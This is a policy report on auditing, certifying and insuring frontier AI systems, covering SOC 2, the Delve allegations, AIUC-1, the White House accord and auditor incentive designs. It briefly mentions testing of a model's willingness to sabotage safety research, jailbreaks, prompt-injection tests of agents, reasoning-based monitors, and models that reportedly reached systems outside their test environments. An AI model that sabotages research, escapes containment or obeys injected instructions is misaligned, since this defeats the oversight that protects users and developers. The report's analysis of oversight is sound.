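Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates should lapse when a system changes. The simplest version is an expiry date. A more demanding one is "live certification", in which the developer keeps an up-to-date record of the assumptions behind each finding and warns the auditor of planned changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

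Planes and the firms that maintain them change much less often than AI models, however, and an AI model's behaviour can shift gradually. A strict rule that cancelled a certificate after every fix could also discourage safety improvements, because developers would have a reason to save them up. OpenAI, for example, changed the system that AISI had tested when it blocked the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. A loose rule would let a developer describe a major change as routine. One way to reduce both problems would be to let the developer install an urgent fix immediately and have the auditor decide afterwards whether the old findings still hold.

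### The US order on early government access

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of the most advanced models to give the US government access 30 days before public release. An earlier outline asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the White House dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after the industry complained of overregulation. The order bars federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance clearance for AI products. A developer can therefore refuse access, or release a model that did badly in the government's tests.

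Federal agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' capabilities. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and codebreaking, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order focuses on cybersecurity. It also extends limited early access to some operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the time to fix weaknesses a new model might expose.

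Thirty days is enough for a three-week test and leaves nine days to deal with the results. It is too short for the level 2 audit that Brundage and colleagues want for leading developers, which takes months. A 90-day window would have allowed one, but it is longer than the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A developer releasing models at that pace would have had one or two finished models waiting at any time, and each would have reached the public 60 days later than under the 30-day window. If the models' capabilities helped defenders as much as OpenAI argues, that delay would have harmed security as well as the developer's business.

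Another objection to the classified process is that it may hide the results as well as the tests. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test could teach attackers which methods work or let developers train their models to pass. But a voluntary test with no legal penalty relies on developers' concern for their reputations, which a result known only to the government cannot damage. If the results stay classified, customers cannot avoid a model that did badly, and independent researchers cannot check whether the criteria were sensible. The government could publish the names of the models it tested, how long it had them and a general conclusion without revealing the tests. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 uses private auditors instead.

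### Public or private testers

Stein and colleagues compare nine high-risk industries and argue that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models. They look at how much harm an industry could do, how sensitive its information is and how expensive it is to verify companies' claims. All three are high for advanced AI. A test that requires access to a model's internal workings might expose information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a private auditor that depends on the developer for work has less reason to pay for an expensive check.

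Stein and colleagues would leave other work to private auditors under public supervision, including governance reviews, security reviews and tests that need only a model's ordinary outputs. Other industries already have established markets for much of this work. But the public body would need staff in proportion to the industry's risk, size and concentration. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as regulators have in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

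Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can find the staff or keep pace with AI, and they worry about giving a single institution too much power over it. They want private organisations to carry out most audits, while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. The PCAOB oversees American audit firms in a similar way.

The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol partly answers the objection about pace. Before the model's release, AISI tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, its willingness to sabotage safety research and the strength of its safeguards. AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI early enough for the company to fix them before launch. This one case does not show that a government could examine every frontier model in the same depth, and few governments have an institute like AISI.

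Being a public body does not give a tester authority. AISI tested Sol under a partnership with OpenAI, and OpenAI decided what AISI could see and whether to act on the results. The European Commission has the legal authority that AISI lacks, but its evaluation unit is small.

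## Certificates bought for customers and insurers

OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 Sol after testers had broken its safeguards because the testers had no power to stop the release. Customers have more power over an ordinary software supplier because they can refuse to buy. Large American businesses commonly ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report before they let a supplier handle their data. In the report, an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security. No law requires the report, so it is a commissioned audit. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, works similarly and can also qualify an agent for insurance.

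### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's membership body, writes the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Licensed, independent certified public accountants (CPAs) apply them, according to Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing.

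The supplier describes its system, chooses controls and asserts that they meet the criteria. The accountant then tests those controls and gives an opinion. PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook followed the same pattern, except that Facebook also wrote the criteria.

There are two types of report. Suppose a supplier promises to close departing employees' accounts within 24 hours. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that a suitable procedure exists on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, which usually covers three to twelve months, the auditor samples the people who left during that period and checks when the supplier closed their accounts.

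The whole process normally takes six to twelve months, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. A supplier with good records can have a past period examined, but one that has just introduced its controls must wait until the audit period has passed. Customers usually want a new report every year. Between reports, many suppliers send a letter, not checked by an auditor, stating that nothing important has changed.

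A SOC 2 report's authority comes from customers, who can make it a condition of buying, and from state licensing boards, which can discipline an accountant who signs without doing the work. But the supplier chooses and pays the accountant, and can keep an unfavourable report to itself. Suppliers often announce that they have "completed" an examination, which they can say whatever the auditor concluded. DocuSend announced that it had completed a Type 1 examination (O'Bannon, *DocuSend Completes SOC 2 Type I Examination*, 2026), and GruntWorx a Type 2 (O'Bannon, *GruntWorx Completes SOC 2 Type 2 Examination*, 2026).

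The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 trust services criteria and will take comments on its draft until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November 2026, the AICPA also proposed changes to how a report must describe the supplier's system.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to cut the work from months to days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of faking much of the process. The writer claimed to work for a former client and to have collaborated with employees of other clients.

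The investigation drew on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of clients' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a cybersecurity research firm, summarises the main claims:

- Nearly identical boilerplate appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors.
- All 259 Type 2 reports had the same auditor's conclusion word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.
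- Someone had written audit conclusions before the observation periods ended.
- Reports marked controls as effective although evidence was missing, for instance on who had access to systems.

DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that more than 99 per cent of its recent clients had used one of two audit firms.

Delve denied the allegations. It said it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It described the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates. AIChief, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve called the article "misleading".

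The matching text is limited evidence that the auditors skipped testing, because accountants use standard wording for their opinions. A repeated error could come from a shared template even if each auditor had tested the controls. The claim that conclusions came before the evidence is much more serious, because a template would not explain an opinion on months that had not yet happened. Proving it would require dated drafts and the auditors' working papers, which a licensing board or court could demand.

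The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and a class action followed, according to WeMoral, but neither event establishes that the allegations are true. As of December 2026, neither the AICPA nor any state licensing board or court appears to have made a public finding on them.

### Why everyone involved may prefer a fast report

DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve shows the pressure on a supplier. The employer wanted to "get the job done quickly and move on". Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the employer threatened to use a competitor. It also added a second certification and a 200-hour security test. The employer then had no time to rewrite its security policies, so it adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. This admission is more credible than the accusations against others because it reflects badly on the writer's own side.

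Delay can cost a supplier more than the audit does. Suppose a supplier needs a SOC 2 report to start a contract worth $120,000 a year. Each month of waiting costs it $10,000 in revenue, which is more than DeepDelver's employer paid in total.

The customer's staff may be in a hurry too. The team that wants the software cannot use it until the purchasing department has the report, and that department may only need to show that it asked for one. The auditor can take on more clients by working faster. If a software company sends the auditor most of those clients, a reputation for being slow or asking awkward questions could cost the auditor far more than one fee. The people whose data the supplier will hold would benefit most from a careful audit, but they have no part in the deal.

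These incentives resemble those of a bond issuer shopping for a rating. Most SOC 2 reports may still be useful, because auditors can lose their licences and a supplier that suffers a breach can lose its customers. But a software company that prepares the evidence does not hold an accountant's licence, so it does not face the same penalty as an auditor. Jeff Brown, an adviser at IANS, said the case showed "how much the market has prioritized speed over control effectiveness".

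A customer could guard against a careless audit by choosing a few controls at random and asking for the original evidence. This is less thorough than the re-measurement in Gujarat but would reveal missing records. IANS recommends that suppliers check five to ten of their own controls this way and confirm that their auditors designed the tests themselves.

### How AIUC-1 tests an AI agent

SOC 2 examines a company's general controls, but an AI agent can still leak data or act without permission when those controls work as described. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover such failures. One of AIUC's founders was an early employee of Anthropic and another was chief operating officer of METR, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

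AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in July 2026. The response gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company using the agent can restrict which payment tools the agent may call, limit the size or number of transactions and keep a record of every call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions.

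The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Schellman was the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. After the parties agree which agent to assess, there are four steps:

1. AIUC helps the company collect evidence and identify gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to fix them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats. These include prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the agent, as well as attempts to make it leak data or invent facts.
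4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, had to undergo more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AINews.

The controls on catastrophic harm appear weaker. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and effects on society, and advises customers to ask what tests support them.

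AIUC also lets the company decide what to certify, and the standard does not define "AI agent". A company could certify a cautious version of its customer-service agent while selling another version with access to more tools. Zeltser advises customers to check which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

### Quarterly retests and changing models

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must have technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. Quarterly testing is much more frequent than a yearly SOC 2 report, but it may still be too slow for an agent whose underlying model changes every few weeks.

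If each model version lasts *L* weeks, tests come every *T* weeks and *L* is no longer than *T*, the share of time for which someone has tested the current version is on average

share tested = *L* / (2*T*)

This assumes that test dates are unrelated to model changes and that results arrive immediately. With a new model every eight weeks, testing every 13 weeks would cover about 31 per cent of the year (8/26), compared with 8 per cent for yearly testing. Customers would still be using an untested combination of agent and model for more than two-thirds of the year. An agent company can increase this coverage by keeping the old model until it has tested the new one.

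AIUC proposed a remedy to the Financial Stability Board. It would treat a change as material if it could reasonably alter the system's risk or undermine an earlier conclusion. Examples include a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and a serious incident. The assessor would then retest only the affected parts if the company could show that the rest had not changed. This gives auditors a list of triggers, but they would still have to decide which changes matter. AIUC made the proposal for banks and other financial institutions, so existing AIUC-1 certificates may not all follow these rules.

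AIUC also prefers records of an agent's actions over the model's written reasoning, because the reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer. Records of actions are harder to misinterpret and would show an unauthorised payment. But the monitors in AISI's tests of Sol worked better when they had access to its reasoning, so an auditor has good reason to ask for both.

### The roles that AIUC combines

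AIUC has taken on work that SOC 2 divides among several organisations:

| Role | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AICPA | AIUC |
| Approves auditors | State licensing boards | AIUC |
| Helps the company prepare | Consultants or software companies | AIUC |
| Tests the controls or agent | CPA firm | AIUC tests the agent; an accredited auditor examines the controls |
| Issues the result | CPA firm | AIUC |
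| Sells related insurance | No one within the scheme | AIUC, with the backing of traditional insurers |

The company that wants the certificate hires and pays the auditor, who may hope for repeat business. AIUC earns money from certification and insurance, so it benefits when more companies seek certificates. It told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest in outside assurance. AIUC-1 scores 2 out of 3 for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

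AIUC also helps fix an agent before testing it, so it is partly checking its own work. A tester who recommended a safeguard may be slower to notice that it does not solve the problem. Schellman says that it only assesses and gives no advice. This protects the audit of the controls, but not the technical tests, which AIUC runs itself.

To become accredited, an audit firm must complete an audit under observation. Sensiba, an accounting firm, received provisional status during its observed audit and became fully accredited in November 2026. Other accredited or participating firms include BDO, Grant Thornton and Coalfire. AIUC can remove a poor auditor, but no higher body oversees AIUC in a similar way. By contrast, an outside body accredits the firms that certify companies under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

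Combining the roles has made the scheme quick to build. AIUC announced its first funding in July 2025, and ElevenLabs had an insured, certified agent by February 2026. A single company can also use what it learns from tests and claims to improve the standard within months, without waiting for a standards committee. Separating the roles would take longer but would make it easier to notice if the tests were too lenient.

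In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

The partnership brings AIUC-1 closer to an established profession with licences and rules on independence. But the AICPA's members will sell the new audits, so its endorsement is less independent than a disinterested regulator's would be. If AIUC continues to write the AI criteria, run the technical tests and sell the insurance, involving more accountants will not resolve the conflicts of interest between those roles.

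### The case for letting insurers order audits

AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive failures. A rating agency, by contrast, does not repay investors when a bond it rated highly defaults. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, pointed to car insurers, which helped develop crash tests, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry.

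Insurers can try to prevent accidents as well as charge risky customers higher premiums. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains that car insurers offer safety training, monitor customers' driving and invest in research on safer headlights, because each accident they prevent saves them a claim. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that insurers would be better judges of AI safety than certifiers whom developers choose and pay, because insurers have their own capital at risk.

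The crash-test precedent differs from AIUC-1 in who pays and who chooses what is tested. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which usually buys the cars it tests from dealers, so the carmaker does not pay for a certificate or choose the car. An AI insurer could copy this by appointing an auditor, paying the fee and making the auditor's access a condition of the policy. That would earn the top score for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

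AIUC's financial exposure also depends on how the insurance works. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back ElevenLabs' policy, which covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements. If those insurers bear most of the losses, they have the strongest reason to demand careful tests, while AIUC's share may be small compared with its income from certificates. Companies can also get certified without buying a policy, in which case AIUC pays no claims if their agents fail.

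### When an insurer's interests match the public's

An insurer saves money from an audit only if it prevents losses that the insurer would have paid. Three conditions must hold: the policy covers the loss, the victim can attribute it to the insured company, and the loss falls within the policy's limit. A simple model brings them together:

insurer's yearly saving = *d* × *q* × min(*H*, *M*)

Here *d* is the reduction in the yearly probability of harm, *q* is the chance that the harm leads to a successful claim covered by the policy, *H* is the cost of the harm and *M* is the most the policy will pay. In an invented example, an audit reduces the yearly probability of harm from 2 to 1 per cent, half of these harms lead to a successful claim and the policy will pay at most $5 million.

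| Cost of the harm | Expected harm prevented each year | Insurer's expected saving each year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $200 million | $2 million | $25,000 |

The larger harm costs a hundred times as much, but preventing it saves the insurer only two and a half times as much. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit of a frontier AI system would cost at least $300,000. The insurer would not spend that to save $25,000 a year, though the audit would be worth several times its cost to society.

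Sharing the audit could change this result. If the insurer had sold 100 such policies to companies that all used the same AI model, one audit of that model could save the insurer up to $2.5 million a year. But a single flaw in the model could also trigger 100 claims at once and cost the insurer $500 million. Insurers need more capital to cover such volatile losses, as LawAI points out, and may decide not to offer the policies. Rival insurers might also use the audit's findings without helping to pay for the audit.

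Insurers have little reason to act on some harms, even those that are certain to occur. If an AI system slightly worsens the advice that millions of people receive, few will know what caused their loss or find it worth suing over. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may not be able to prove that the developer was legally responsible. A disaster could also cost far more than the developer and its insurers could pay. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a LawAI research memo, finds that insurance cannot fully solve the problems of developers without enough money, simultaneous losses and unexpected changes in legal doctrine. It still concludes that insurance would improve the incentives of developers with little capital.

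An insurer can also avoid some claims more cheaply by excluding them from the policy. This protects the insurer but does not directly prevent the harm. A company that cannot insure a risk may decide to reduce it, but it has little reason to do so if it does not expect to pay for the damage.

### What insurers cover in practice

Most insurers have decided for now that they cannot insure AI liability, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. They are narrowing their general liability, cyber and product policies and adding exclusions for AI. A smaller group of specialist agencies, Lloyd's of London agents and reinsurer-backed programmes has started selling cover written specifically for AI. Their approaches differ widely, and without independent evaluations of models they have little information for setting prices.

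The available cover is small compared with the worst harms. Agent Insured, an online market guide, says premiums for $5 million of cover start at $15,000 to $45,000 a year in 2026, depending on the company's sector, how it manages AI and how much the system does on its own. The guide describes these figures as early observations, and they do not include the price of covering a developer whose model serves hundreds of millions of people. An AIUC-1 certificate or similar evidence may help a company get cover, since the guide reports that outside validation shortens an insurer's review.

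The insurer QBE instead offers cover against fines under the EU AI Act, but only to companies that show they follow the Act's governance rules, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. QBE therefore does not need to invent its own criteria. However, an insurer that pays only for regulatory fines has a reason to check for breaches that a regulator might punish, not for every danger to the public.

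Insurers' reluctance could lead to better audits. Tech Policy Press argues that companies that cannot get insurance will have a reason to develop clearer safety standards, and notes that insurers also struggled to assess cyber risks in the 2010s. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, suggests how this could happen if companies adopt safer practices to earn lower premiums and those practices become cheaper as more companies use them.

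That process depends on companies wanting insurance. *Insuring emerging risks*, a 2025 LawAI paper, explains that liability law creates much of the demand in many industries, because companies buy cover for damage they might have to pay for. If a court is unlikely to hold an AI developer liable, the developer has less need for a policy, and an insurer has less power to insist on an audit. Compulsory insurance would create demand, but insurers would still need to be willing to offer the cover.

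## The White House accord and proposals to put law behind private auditors

The leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising that their companies would hire outside auditors. No law, customer or insurer required them to. Audits under the accord are commissioned audits, but the pressure for them comes from a government instead of a market. Other proposals would give private auditors of AI legal backing through a licence, an official overseer, or a payer other than the developer.

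### What the companies signed

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice but not the accord, while Meta refused the Code and signed the accord. The two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks:

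- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them

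The outside auditor judges whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But each company decides what these are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully give a favourable report on a weak control that works as designed. PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook had the same flaw, because PwC tested the controls that Facebook's managers had listed.

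The board committee has less power than independent directors have under some other arrangements. Independent directors hire and pay the auditors of American listed companies, and must approve Facebook's choice of assessor. The accord has the committee provide oversight and receive reports but does not reserve the choice of auditor for it, so managers can choose who checks their work. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government.

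### Deadlines for hiring, but not for reporting

The accord set no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published the deadlines they had agreed on. The table follows the account in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
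| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies therefore have 93 days from signing the accord to hire an auditor. By comparison, X's first auditor under the Digital Services Act started work 17 months after the EU adopted the law. But set-up time should be counted until the first report, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met its commitment even if the auditor takes two years to report. Companies face no penalty for missing the 31 December deadline.

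Companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so some may agree on a scope and a fee before they know what the auditor will be checking. An auditor hired that early could prepare properly, but it could also end up advising on the standards and then judging whether the company meets them. The board committees are unlikely to have much outside evidence at their January meetings, because even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months.

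The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the external auditor the job of monitoring "model safety". The statement does not define that term, which could cover more than checking whether controls operate as intended.

### Government pressure without legal force

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

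The accord's anchor is weak in all three parts: compulsion, criteria and consequences. The pressure to comply comes from the embarrassment of publicly letting down a president and from the companies' interest in good relations with an administration that buys AI and controls exports of Nvidia's chips. The companies write the criteria. The only consequence the text attaches to a bad audit is the company's duty to fix what the auditor finds. Political pressure can still work, as the December deadlines show, but only while the administration cares about the result.

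Existing law might cover some audit failures. The FTC's case against Facebook began with allegations that the company had broken promises to users, and a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit could face a similar accusation of deception. Such a case would punish false statements about an audit, but not a superficial audit that the developer described accurately. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball points out, left out the FTC.

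### Auditors want rules for auditors

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, a firm that had helped design a developer's controls could accept a narrow scope, test those controls and approve them. A customer might take the firm's report as an endorsement of the whole system.

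Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, and an independent check on audit quality. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both writers have a commercial interest in rules on qualifications. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Sullivan is a vice president for strategy at A-LIGN, which sells SOC 2 and other compliance audits, according to A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan*. Such rules could bring their firms work and keep out cheaper competitors. They could also keep out non-profits such as METR, which has more experience of testing frontier models than most accounting firms but no accountant's licence. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and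 assurance professionals each know things the other does not, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

Anyone can check the critics' central criticism against the accord, which calls the auditor, the assessments and the board committee "independent" without defining the term. The SEC's rule on auditors of company accounts, by contrast, includes tests for shared interests and for auditors who check their own work. The signatories could answer much of the criticism by adopting a similar definition, without waiting for Congress.

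### The case for starting without a law

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The accord leaves room for a later law, with wording that it "may make sense to codify these steps", and the companies commit to the steps whether or not a law follows, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

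A voluntary start is attractive partly because the alternative in September was no federal requirement. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to legislation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". The need was also pressing because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had by then disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases.

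Early audits could also make a later law easier to write. By each hiring an auditor, six large developers would begin to give assessors the experience that EU lawmakers found lacking. Their disputes over access and scope would show lawmakers which terms a statute needs to settle. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and lawmakers could adopt the parts that work.

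This argument is convincing only if outsiders can learn from the audits. If the reports stay confidential, lawmakers won't see the methods or the failures. The companies might also point to the accord as a reason not to legislate. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Pascal's claim is too strong, since outside testers have already helped OpenAI fix weaknesses without any of these. But voluntary testing did not oblige OpenAI to delay a release when the testers expected to find more weaknesses.

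### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious use of private organisations in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. The design works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
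2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their rules and tests can achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must sign up with a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, checks its clients and acts on breaches.
5. The government monitors the regulators' results and can withdraw a licence.

A licensed regulator would both write the criteria and audit against them, which is the main reason the design would be fast. It could change its tests as soon as a new kind of model appeared, whereas notified bodies under the EU's AI Act have had to wait for official standards. Competition would give it a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The state would still require companies to submit to such a regulator.

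Competition could also make regulators lenient, since the companies they police are their customers. A developer could look for the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers shop for ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring whether each regulator achieves the required outcome. That is feasible for car accidents, which happen often enough to compare, but much harder for catastrophes, which are rare.

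Suppose that each developer under a strict regulator has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and each developer under a lax regulator has a 2 per cent chance. If each regulator oversees six developers for five years, the strict one has a 74 per cent chance of a clean record (0.99^30) and the lax one 55 per cent (0.98^30). A government that saw two clean records would have almost no basis for telling the regulators apart, although one allowed twice the risk. It would have to judge them by more frequent events, such as near misses or failures to catch a known jailbreak, and those may not predict disasters well.

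### An overseer for AI auditors

A public body could instead leave the audits to private firms and inspect the firms, as the PCAOB does for auditors of American listed companies. Deborah Raji, whose research with Xu and colleagues compared American audit schemes, proposed a similar board for AI in November 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the board would certify auditors, set audit standards and oversee audits. The proposal also includes a national incident-reporting system to help decide which AI systems to audit first, and a legal right for certified auditors to obtain data with a regulator's help.

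The right to data gives evaluators access that inspections alone cannot secure. A PCAOB inspector can criticise an accountant for gathering too little evidence because the accountant could have refused to sign the accounts, but an AI evaluator who depends on a developer's invitation may have had no way to get more. If evaluators had no guaranteed access, an overseer would often blame them for restrictions that developers had imposed.

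An overseer would also need standards to inspect against. BSA (2024), a software industry association, observes that cybersecurity audits are generally voluntary but rest on well-established standards, including the AICPA's. AI has no equally settled tests for many dangerous capabilities, so a new overseer might spend its first years writing them, or might inspect paperwork because it is easier to judge. It could begin with narrower questions that need no new science, such as whether the auditor tested the version on sale, whether it kept its evidence, and whether another tester could reproduce its results on a stored copy of the model.

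There are also few AI auditors to oversee. If only three or four organisations could examine a frontier developer, a board might hesitate to suspend one of them, just as a regulator might hesitate to suspend a Big Four accounting firm. The board might be especially reluctant if its members depended on a government that wanted lighter regulation.

### Payment from a common fund

Even with an overseer, developers would still pay their auditors directly unless lawmakers changed that too. Under a levy, developers would pay into a fund, and a public or independent body would choose the auditors and pay them from it. An auditor could then report problems at a developer without losing the next contract. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully under a package of reforms that included central payment.

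The cost would be small for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million. At that price, yearly audits of the accord's six signatories would cost about $6 million. Repeating a fifth of the work, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors' readings, would add about $1.2 million. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of $500 million, but 2 per cent for one with a turnover of $50 million, which is a reason to base the levy on revenue instead of charging every company the same amount.

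A harder problem is who would run the fund. Its managers would need enough expertise to pick a suitable auditor and set a fee that covers the necessary tests. If the fee were too low, auditors would skip some of those tests, as they probably did at the prices Gujarat's factories used to pay. Developers would also object to opening their systems to an auditor they had not chosen, whose security they might doubt. Strict confidentiality rules and a right to object to a particular auditor for a stated reason would partly address this concern.

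A fund also does not remove every tie between auditor and developer. METR, for example, would still rely on developers for access to the models it uses in its own research. A levy could pay for that access too. The levy would probably have to be required by law, because a developer could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report.

### Rewards for finding faults

Changing who pays an auditor does not ensure that the auditor works hard. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) concludes that motivating auditors only with a bounty for each serious fault they find can backfire. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated companies and private regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn more. Companies learned to match their behaviour to how much effort their regulators made, which removed the regulators' reward for making an effort.

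A simplified example shows why. Suppose a careful audit catches every serious fault, a careless audit catches none, and the careful audit costs $200,000 more. Auditors earn a $1 million bounty for each fault they find. If companies can tell which auditors are careful, they will behave safely under those auditors and cut corners under the others. The careful auditors then find nothing, earn no bounty and are $200,000 worse off than their careless rivals. A bigger bounty would not help them, because they would still have no faults to report.

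Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government rewards every regulator except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. In the example, a careful auditor keeps the reward because its clients are safe, while a careless auditor risks losing it. If *R* is the reward, *d* the chance that the government discovers a missed fault and *C* the extra cost of careful work, being careful pays when

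*d* × *R* > *C*

With a reward of $1 million and an extra cost of $200,000, the government would have to find more than one in five missed faults. If it found only one in ten, the reward would have to exceed $2 million. The government therefore needs a way to learn what auditors missed, such as repeat tests or compulsory incident reports, or it would pay careless auditors as much as careful ones.

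The advantage also depends on companies being able to tell careful auditors from careless ones. They often can if auditors acquire reputations, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. If companies could not tell, the $1 million bounty would encourage careful work as long as more than 20 per cent of companies had a serious fault. The vigilant reward would require an even higher share, because it also relies on the government finding the faults that auditors miss. As companies became safer, both payments would lose their effect. One solution would be to occasionally give auditors a model with a planted fault, so that careful auditors would have something to find even when real faults were rare.

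### What American lawmakers have proposed

Several of these designs already exist in other fields or in proposals for AI:

| Design | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Licensed private bodies | Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act; a June 2026 draft bill in the US House; a California bill of 2025 |
| Public overseer of auditors | The PCAOB, for auditors of listed companies |
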